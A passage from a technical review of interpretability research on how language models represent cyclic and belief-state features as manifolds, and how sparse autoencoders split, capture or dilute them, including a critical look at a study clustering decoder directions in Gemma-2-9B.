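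Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give another reason for the extra dimensions. Each layer reads activations through dot products. If the hours lie on a circle, a dot product can only give a wave with one broad peak a day, but if the representation includes several harmonics, a dot product can combine them into a narrow peak around noon. They also note that the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues weave up and down in a third principal component, which a two-dimensional plot does not show.

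These curves are a problem for any method that must fix the dimension of its subspaces in advance. A method that fits planes can split the three-harmonic curve of hours into three separate features. In the second plane, 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. coincide, and in the third, 1 a.m., 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. do. The definition of Engels and colleagues would treat the three planes as one feature, because a point's position in the first determines its position in the other two. But a method that only fits planes doesn't test for this dependence. Setting the dimension to six would capture this curve, but could also merge three unrelated planes.

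Self-expression doesn't need the dimension in advance, but it needs more points than dimensions. It could link 24 hours that span six dimensions. Seven weekdays with three harmonics would also span six dimensions, but writing one day in terms of the others would then require all six of them.

### Shapes from word statistics

Some of these shapes follow from how often words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them for word embeddings, simple models that assign one vector to each word. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix M with entries

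$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities.

The derivation assumes that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Shifting every month by one then leaves the matrix unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles per year. The vector for the month at angle θ is therefore

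$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ \dots),$$

up to an overall scale. This is the curve of hours again, except that the harmonics now have different sizes. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with time. For an exponential with decay length σ, in half-years, the sizes are

$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

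The variances shrink as n grows, which explains why the top two principal components show a plain circle and later ones show ripples. For a finely divided cycle, such as the days of the year, this formula puts at most 61% of the variance in the first plane, and reaching 95% takes at least 12 planes. It takes this many because the exponential has a sharp peak at zero distance, and a smoother falloff would need fewer planes.

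For a quantity with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. It also explains why linear probes work on curves. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight scale, and each additional component improves the approximation. The predicted shapes closely match those found in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

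The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence entries for all pairs of months (except "May", which is ambiguous and was left out) to zero, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season, and their combined effect far outweighs that of the missing entries.

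*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which treats each month as a separate feature, reaches a similar result with real text. It describes an autoencoder that compresses a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The months form a circle in its weights, and PCA on the raw month data also gives a circle. Because the features are correlated, their overlap helps the autoencoder reconstruct them. For example, "Christmas" is easier to reconstruct when "December" is present.

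When 12 artificial features had cyclic correlations, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle only if it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others. Karkada and colleagues start from a continuous variable, the time of year, instead of 12 separate features, but the same co-occurrence statistics are consistent with both descriptions.

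### What a statistical origin says about use

GPT-2 and word embeddings both contain the circle of months but can't calculate with it, so finding that a shape comes from the statistics of the data doesn't show that a model uses it. The model may still use the shape, because later layers can learn to exploit any structure that earlier ones provide, and only interventions can show whether it does.

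Interventions show that the models use the subspaces for numbers and character counts, even if the fitted shapes are incomplete. Nobody has reported interventions for star positions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich note that several of their models can state star positions much more accurately than the sphere represents them. For instance, gpt-oss-120b has the weakest sphere, but places over 70% of the objects within 1° when asked for coordinates. They leave open the possibility that the sphere only reflects which objects texts mention together.

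Co-occurrence is a less natural explanation for character counts, because no token gives the length of the current line. The model has to construct the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues traced how it begins to do this. In the first layer, several attention heads each add a vector along nearly a single direction, with a size that depends on the tokens since the last line break. The curve appears only in the sum of these vectors.

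## How sparse autoencoders split a multidimensional feature

Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary units for character counts, each responding to a different range of counts. No single unit represented the count, and someone inspecting them one at a time could easily miss that they belong together. Researchers call this feature splitting. An SAE may split a feature because it can use only a few latents at once, or because learning extra directions can lower its sparsity penalty.

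### One active direction on a circle

Suppose a feature's values fill a circle of radius 1 and only one SAE latent may be active for each point. If the nearest decoder direction is at an angle φ from a point, the best multiple of that direction reconstructs the point with an error of sin φ. Keeping the error to at most 5% therefore requires φ to be at most 2.87°. If coefficients can have either sign, each direction covers two opposite arcs of 5.7°, so 32 directions cover the circle. SAE latents are usually non-negative, so each direction covers only one arc and 63 are needed. If two latents may be active at once, two perpendicular directions reproduce every point exactly when coefficients can have either sign, and three directions 120° apart do so when latents are non-negative.

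An error of 5% is a strict standard. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves an error of about 39%, at which eight non-negative directions cover the circle. The calculation also assumes that activations occur all the way around the circle. If they occur only at the seven weekdays, seven directions reproduce them exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi generalize the count to a feature that occupies d dimensions. Let t be the length of the feature's vectors, ε the largest allowed error and k the number of decoder directions that may be active at once. If k is less than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

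$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions gives zero error. For the circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions. For a six-dimensional feature, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000 with one active direction, by 100 with two and by 10 with three.

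The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. N directions contain at most $kN^k$ groups of up to k directions, so their bands can cover a patch of fixed area only if $N^k$ is at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the k-th root gives the bound.

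The feature therefore has to fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and a curve, such as the one for character counts, does not. With one active direction, the number of directions needed to cover a curve is roughly proportional to its length, however many dimensions it bends through. The three-harmonic curve for the hours of the day is 2.2 times as long as a circle, so about 140 non-negative directions would cover it to within 5%.

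The bound also applies to activations that contain other features, but k then limits the number of active directions across the whole activation. Most SAEs allow far more active latents than a weekday plane has dimensions. With 64 active latents and 20 active planes, an SAE has about three latents per plane, so the limit doesn't force it to split the planes.

To test the effect of the limit, Dalili and Mahdavi ran TopK SAEs on artificial data. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. The data had 256 features of up to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, with four features active at a time. The table shows how many latents accounted for 90% of the reconstruction within a feature's subspace.

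| Active latents allowed | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one for positive values and one for negative values. With 32, they split the largest features into hundreds of pieces, and the share of those features' variance that they explained fell from 93% to 47%.

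### Why the ℓ1 penalty rewards extra directions

An ℓ1 penalty favors splitting a plane even when the SAE can use any number of latents. Suppose the decoder already contains two perpendicular directions in the plane. A vector of length 1 halfway between them has a higher loss than one along either direction, because its coefficients have a larger ℓ1 norm. If the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm, adding a third direction along the diagonal reduces the diagonal vector's lowest possible loss from 0.131 to 0.095.

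Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens for any subspace of two or more dimensions. If the decoder has a perpendicular basis and the penalty's weight is λ, the best code shrinks every coefficient by λ. This leaves an error of size λ along every axis, at least for points whose coordinates all exceed λ in absolute value. Now add a unit direction with coordinates c. If a point's coordinates have the same signs as those of c, the dot product of the new direction with the error is $\lambda\|c\|_1$. This is larger than λ unless the new direction lies along an axis, so using it lowers the squared-error term by more than it adds to the penalty. The loss for such a point falls by at least

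$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,(\|c\|_1 - 1)^2.$$

The SAE can leave the new latent at zero for all other points, so the average loss falls. Similarly, if a dictionary of fixed size contains the basis and some duplicates, rotating one duplicate slightly toward the diagonal lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not a local minimum.

However, the gain from each extra direction shrinks quickly. For n evenly spaced lines in a plane, reproducing a vector of length 1 exactly requires an average ℓ1 norm of $(2n/\pi)\tan(\pi/2n)$. The table compares this average with the largest error when only one line may be active. An SAE with non-negative latents needs two latents per line.

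| Lines in the plane | Average ℓ1 norm | Largest error with one active line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.273 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.055 | 38% |
| 8 | 1.013 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.003 | 10% |
| 32 | 1.001 | 5% |

Going from two lines to four achieves 80% of the possible reduction in the penalty, so the penalty strongly favors splitting a plane into a few pieces but only weakly favors dividing it more finely.

The proof covers only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere, and assumes the best possible code for every point. In a real SAE, a direction used for one feature is not available for another. The result also does not cover TopK training, as Dalili and Mahdavi state, because a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents without penalizing their size.

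Trained SAEs split circular features. In the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 latents that responded to month names and rarely to other text. Twelve of these latents each dominated a different part of the circle of months.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold that lies in a k-dimensional subspace. In capture, a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point to within a small error. In shattering, each latent responds to its own patch of the manifold, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, the latents respond to overlapping patches, with several active at each point, and no group of k latents reconstructs the whole manifold.

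They also prove a condition for capture. Suppose that k decoder directions span the manifold's subspace and that the coherence of the whole dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions, is below

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold to within a constant multiple of that error. The limit on coherence is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for a six-dimensional subspace.

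Requiring a coherence below 1/3 rules out splitting in a plane, because the dictionary can then have at most two directions there. Any three lines through the origin of a plane include two that are at most 60° apart, and the cosine of that angle is at least 1/2. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible with an unsplit dictionary, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Dalili and Mahdavi's result suggests that training with an ℓ1 penalty often doesn't.

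A trained SAE also falls short of the ideal decoder, which finds coefficients for the learned dictionary by orthogonal matching pursuit, one direction at a time. The trained encoder computes all its latents in a single step and can easily activate the wrong ones. The ideal coefficients can also be negative, whereas two non-negative latents can reproduce less than half of a circle centered on the origin, although a bias that shifts the origin may help.

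Bhalla and colleagues first looked for the three regimes in artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and added them four at a time. As they raised the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 3 to 25, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. This was a fairly easy test, because the subspaces of the 48 shapes total about 126 dimensions, so there is no superposition in the strict sense.

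### Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran a test on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text. One type uses an ℓ1 penalty, and the other four (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) control the number of active latents more directly. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

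They then wrote or collected labeled texts for nine known manifolds, including colors, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. For each manifold, they chose latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder direction explained the most remaining variance. After each choice, they measured how well the chosen latents alone reconstructed the manifold. If the SAE had captured the manifold, this score would stop rising once they had chosen as many latents as the subspace had dimensions. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the score kept rising well beyond that point, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

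Individual latents responded to parts of each manifold. For years, some latents were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, different latents dominated around different days. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, describes a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature manifold, and one for the effects of extreme heat that is active at the other.

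The evidence that the SAEs don't capture these manifolds is fairly good, but it may overstate how many latents they split each one across. Choosing latents greedily may not find the smallest sufficient group. The texts for a manifold can also differ in other ways, and some of the additional latents may represent those differences instead of the manifold. For instance, the weekday sentences mention different times of day, which Gupta and colleagues found to be represented almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

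Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another. The SAEs' decoder directions matched only weakly, but the geometry of each manifold matched closely across SAEs when the comparison used only activations from that manifold. Two SAEs can therefore divide a circle at different places and still preserve the same circle. This may partly explain why training an SAE twice on the same data gives different latents.

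### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE has split a manifold, one has to find the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by which ones are active on the same inputs, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

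$$p(s) \propto \prod_i e^{h_i s_i}\ \prod_{i<j} e^{J_{ij} s_i s_j}.$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other given the states of all the other latents, and it is zero exactly when i and j are independent given those states. For example, latents for skis and snowmen may often be active in the same texts because both words occur in texts about winter. If a third latent represents winter and fully explains this connection, the coupling between the other two is zero.

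Latents that capture a manifold together are active at the same time, so their couplings are positive, while latents that shatter it have negative couplings because each is active only when the others are not. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore cluster latents by the absolute value of their couplings, then check whether each cluster's activity is concentrated in a few principal components.

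To compare Ising couplings with other ways of grouping latents, they took the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperature) and computed the similarity of every pair under each measure. A good measure should give high values within a manifold and low values between manifolds. Ising couplings did this clearly, but so did conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activation sizes did not.

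Cosine similarity fails to group latents that represent the same manifold but point in different directions, such as two perpendicular latents that span a plane. Latents for opposite sides of a circle have a cosine similarity close to −1.

The test was very small, though, because nine latents form only nine pairs within the same manifold and 27 between manifolds. The result is evidence that co-activation helps, but it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler measure, which did equally well.

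The failure on nine latents also doesn't contradict the success of Engels and colleagues with weekdays, because their method relied on chains of neighbors. If 12 decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a cosine of 0.87, and these links connect the whole circle. But three directions 120° apart have cosines of −0.5 with each other, so testing only those three leaves no links. Choosing latents greedily makes this more likely, because the procedure removes what each latent explains before choosing the next, so it tends to avoid similar directions. Cosine clustering might therefore still work on a full dictionary, though the weekday result doesn't show how many other manifolds it missed.

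Bhalla and colleagues also ran the Ising method on a full dictionary of 32,768 latents. It found separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias, though weekdays are not among the examples they report. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They consider the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups.

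### Whether manifolds absorb larger dictionaries

Splitting has a further possible cost if an SAE keeps adding latents to common manifolds instead of learning rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents, the SAE should minimize

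$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

This assumes that every latent serves only one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular.

If a feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for it, and a larger dictionary learns rarer features. On a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the SAE adds latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The best number of latents for feature i is then proportional to

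$$i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because the most common manifolds take a fixed share of new latents. For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, ten times as many latents would find only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where the only manifold was also the most common feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

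Whether a manifold takes up many latents depends on the shape of real features. On artificial points on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. But when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Real features also vary in strength, as Engels and colleagues saw with the weekday circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that manifolds don't take up large numbers of latents.

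The ℓ1 result of Dalili and Mahdavi would predict a further gain even when the distance varies, so the trained encoder probably prevents it. A latent can respond to a short arc of a circle by switching on only when its dot product with the activation vector exceeds a threshold. A longer activation vector exceeds the same threshold over a wider arc, so no single threshold picks out the same arc at every distance.

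Michaud and colleagues then looked for fine splitting in trained SAEs. If an SAE places many latents on a low-dimensional manifold, neighboring decoder directions should have cosines close to 1. With 63 directions spaced evenly around a circle, for example, the cosine between neighbors would be 0.995. Few latents had such close neighbors in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbor above 0.97, but in the one they examined further, those neighbors were never active in 250 million tokens. Close neighbors were more common in an SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1, but they could be duplicates, which an ℓ1 penalty does little to discourage.

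This check can only detect very fine splitting. It would not detect twelve directions evenly spaced around a circle, where neighbors have a cosine of 0.87. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered similar decoder directions in SAEs for Mistral 7B and GPT-2. For Mistral 7B, the typical cluster had 1.7 times as many latents as principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. For GPT-2, it had 2.2 times as many. This suggests some redundancy, but not manifolds that use most of a dictionary's latents.

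Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know α or β for real features. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), which would make α negative and rule out the harmful regime. They also warn that latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies, in part because splitting itself changes how often latents fire.

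*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that the dimension and curvature of the activation manifold in each layer help predict how fast SAE reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. In tests on 150 artificial manifolds, higher intrinsic dimension affected the rate of improvement, while curvature affected the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. But we can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether the latents added to a larger dictionary represent common manifolds or rare features.

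## Clustering decoder directions in Gemma-2-9B

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Levinson, groups latents whose decoder directions lie in a common subspace, rather than grouping them by cosine similarity or co-activation. Levinson runs K-subspaces on the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The goal was to find triangles and tetrahedra in which each point would represent the model's uncertainty about some hidden property of the text.

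### Why uncertainty should form a triangle

The prediction comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

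$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x while moving from state i to state j, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its hidden state is the position in this pattern, and each position initially has probability 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 0, the third is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probabilities of seeing 0 or 1 are therefore the same as they were for the first token, but the belief about the position has changed from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2,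 0).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A belief about three states therefore needs two dimensions. Four probabilities give a point in a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for the simplex in the activations. For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a plane in the 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle. Beliefs in Mess3 are a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so this process can't show that the model represents more than its next prediction. A second process, in which different beliefs often imply the same next-token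 prediction, gave better evidence. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities, but for this process they had to combine the activations of all layers to find the simplex.

Text presumably has many hidden variables at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that beliefs about independent variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Separate beliefs about five variables with three states each would take 10 dimensions, while a single belief over all 243 combinations would take 242. An activation would be a sum of points, one from each variable's triangle, with each triangle in its own plane.

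### From decoder directions to simplices

An SAE could represent a triangle with a separate latent for each corner. These latents might rarely be active together, and their directions are 120° apart when measured from the triangle's center. K-subspaces could still group them, because it only requires their directions to lie near a common subspace.

Levinson used a public Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20, in which about 68 latents are active per token. Levinson initialized K-subspaces with pivoted QR, a standard matrix procedure that picks vectors one at a time, always taking the one with the largest component perpendicular to those already picked. This keeps the chosen vectors well spread out. Levinson ran the clustering with 512 clusters and again with 768, for an average of 32 and 21 latents per cluster, respectively.

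The next step is to fit a simplex to each cluster with AANet, an autoencoder that describes every point as a mixture of K corner points. Its narrow middle layer holds the mixture coordinates, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. Of the 1,280 clusters, Levinson selected 13 candidates that seemed to have three or more corners, and used three random "null" clusters for comparison.

### Five hidden processes in a small transformer

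Levinson first tried the method on a transformer trained on five independent processes at once: three versions of Mess3 and two processes whose belief states form a disk. Each token combined one output from each process, giving a vocabulary of 432. The task was hard, and the transformer predicted 7.1% of tokens correctly, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

In the best setting, K-subspaces divided the SAE's 256 decoder directions into six clusters. Five clusters each matched a different process, and the sixth contained noise. The $R^2$ for predicting each process's beliefs from its cluster ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61.

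This is a better test than the two circles of Engels and colleagues, because every activation was a sum of contributions from all five processes. The subspaces also overlapped, since planes that showed one process clearly often separated the outputs of another. But the five belief shapes need at most about 15 of the transformer's 128 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Levinson also reports the best of many combinations of settings, and nobody could pick out the best one in Gemma this way, because the right answer there is unknown.

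### Corners without a mixture

A simplex can also appear when the model isn't representing a belief. If three unrelated latents are never active together, each activation contains only one of their three directions. Ignoring the latents' strength, the data then consists of three points, which always form a triangle. With more latents, each can cover a different region of the shared space, and together they still fill out a simplex. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact.

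To detect it, Levinson tested whether the mixture coordinates predict the model's next token better than any single latent does. For each of 50 tokens, one regression predicts the token from the mixture coordinates and another from the best latent in the cluster. A cluster passes if the coordinates do significantly better across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on samples near the corners of the simplex and in its interior.

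Five of the 13 candidate clusters passed at least one test. Three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior, including two that passed both. The clearest result came from a cluster of 26 latents, where the coordinates outperformed the best latent on all 50 tokens in both tests. Near the corners, the coordinates had an average $R^2$ of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best latent.

Levinson concludes that tiling can't explain the five clusters that passed. This seems too strong, because a mixture has more than one free coordinate and so can carry more information than one latent. Suppose three equally common kinds of text each activate their own latent, and a certain token follows them with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. The kind of text is never uncertain or mixed, yet the three coordinates predict the token's probability perfectly, while the best single latent has an $R^2$ of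 0.75. A regression on all the latents in the cluster would be a fairer comparison.

Cluster 768_596 may be a case of this kind. Levinson interprets its three corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. But each corner has a single latent that accounts for at least 97% of the cluster's activity there, and the automatic labels for these three latents concern code, charities and conversational phrases. The mixture coordinates beat the best latent on 98% of tokens near the corners but on only 16% in the interior, where their average $R^2$ was about zero. If the coordinates represented a belief, they should be most informative in the interior, because the model would be uncertain there.

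The tests on interior samples are also harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. The abstract states that no null cluster passed either test. The full results table supports this near the corners, where the null clusters won on 0%, 2% and 16% of tokens, but it gives no interior results for the null clusters. The discussion refers to four clusters that passed only in the interior but names just two.

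### Three null clusters are too few

The contrast between five passing candidates and no passing null clusters, which Levinson considers the central result, is weaker evidence than it looks. If candidates and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates 29% of the time. With nine null clusters, all failing, this would have been just below 5%. The p-values for individual clusters, below $10^{-14}$, don't strengthen this contrast. They concern the 50 tokens within one cluster, and those 50 comparisons aren't independent because they use the same samples and latents.

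On the other measures, the null clusters did about as well as the candidates or better. Levinson compared how much the model's predictions differ between corners with how much they differ within a corner, so a ratio of 1 means the corners make no difference. Levinson also steered the model toward a corner while it generated text and measured how often the text became typical of that corner.

| | Candidate clusters | Null clusters |
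|---|---|---|
| Latents per cluster | 4 to 26 | 17 to 51 |
| Passed the prediction test near corners | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Median ratio of differences in predictions | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Average steering score | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Best steering score | 0.419 | 0.358 |

Cluster 768_596 has the best steering score, and Levinson emphasizes that it is the only cluster where prediction and steering agree. But none of the other four clusters that passed the prediction test has a steering score, so no other cluster could have shown such agreement. Seven of the eight candidates with a steering score were below the best null cluster. Even in cluster 768_596, the second-person corner contained 78% of the samples near corners, and the evaluator could hardly recognize its unsteered text.

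Levinson calls the findings preliminary evidence and acknowledges that the null clusters' steering scores overlap with most of the candidates' scores. The study shows that K-subspaces can recover belief subspaces in a small model, but it doesn't yet show that Gemma has belief subspaces.

### Triangles in data without a cause

K-subspaces always returns the requested number of subspaces, even if the directions are random, and AANet always returns a simplex. A subspace found this way is therefore evidence of structure only if the same procedure gives a weaker result on data without that structure.

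Biologists have long argued about the same problem. A program called ParTI fits triangles and other simplices to measurements of organisms or cells, and its users interpret the corners as specialists in different tasks. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang ran it on data with no such specialists. It found a significant triangle in 1,484 repeated measurements of gene activity in a single yeast strain, and the corners had plausible labels, such as protein synthesis and carbohydrate metabolism. It also found significant simplices in 75 of 100 simulations in which traits evolved along a family tree without natural selection, and in 72 of those 75, every corner had distinctive features. When all the simulated species were equally related to one another, ParTI found no significant simplices.

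Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021) called these criticisms baseless, but they also introduced a new method to control for family relationships. Whoever is right about the biology, the simulations show that a null model has to preserve the ordinary relationships among the data points, and that sensible labels do little to rule out false discoveries. Levinson had a language model rate how consistent the candidates' corner labels were, but reports no such ratings for the null clusters.

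For an SAE, the ordinary relationships include how often each latent is active and which latents are active together. A suitable null cluster would match a candidate in size and in these frequencies, but its latents would come from different subspaces. Levinson chose the candidates because they looked like simplices, so the null clusters should go through the same selection, to show how many of 1,280 random groups would look as much like simplices.

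*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a different null, which is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This matters for SAEs because they can find apparently interpretable features even in random transformers. Using a randomized Gemma would test whether the simplices depend on anything the model learned. Matched groups of latents would instead test whether the simplices depend on the clustering, and Levinson's three null clusters address only this second question.

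### Looking for known beliefs

No one seems to have replicated the Gemma results so far. Levinson thinks the main obstacle is the lack of natural text in which the hidden variable is known. Two later studies avoid this problem by supplying the hidden variable themselves, though both use supervised probes instead of clustering to look for beliefs.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. After about 15,000 letters, linear probes could read the belief state from the activations with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the model's predictions moved toward those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did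 not have this effect. Large language models can therefore form belief simplices, at least for long strings of letters from a simple process.

Their controls also show how much the choice of null matters. The main result far exceeds the near-zero $R^2$ of probes for shuffled beliefs, but its advantage is smaller over a control that used sequences in which every letter was independent of the others. On most of the processes that Balcells and colleagues examined closely, probes on these sequences still did surprisingly well at recovering the beliefs that the last 20 letters would imply. Such a belief is a function of recent letters, so a model that merely remembers those letters already contains much of the information needed to recover it. The advantage of the real sequences over the independent ones is therefore a better measure of belief tracking than the comparison with shuffled beliefs.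 This advantage was positive for most processes and larger where theory predicted a larger difference.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to natural language. A Gemma model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on this text and probed it for the belief about which direction was active. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.49. On the same ring-ordered text, a second transformer reached 0.41, even though it was trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in no particular order. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the eight directions rather than from learning their order.

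The transformer's average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the first two principal components, but this was because activations just after a change still contained traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbor. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from those components. A plane fitted to the ring order still explained 38% of the variance between the states. That is not strong evidence on its own, since the average over all 2,520 possible orders is 2/7, or 29%. But the true order ranked first among them, while in both control transformers it ranked near the middle.

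## Dividing activation space into regions or orthogonal subspaces

Levinson could only group directions that an SAE had learned, so the clustering could not find features the SAE had missed. Two other methods find subspaces directly from activations. One divides activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own local directions. The other rotates the space and splits it into a few orthogonal subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible.

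### A mixture of regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a statistical model from the 1990s, the mixture of factor analyzers. It treats each activation as the result of a random process. The process picks one of K regions, with probability $\pi_k$ for region k, starts at that region's center $\mu_k$, moves a random amount along each of R local directions, and adds noise:

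$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The columns of $W_k$ are the local directions, or loadings. The diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share, holds the noise variance of each coordinate. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud, and the density of all activations is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi.$$

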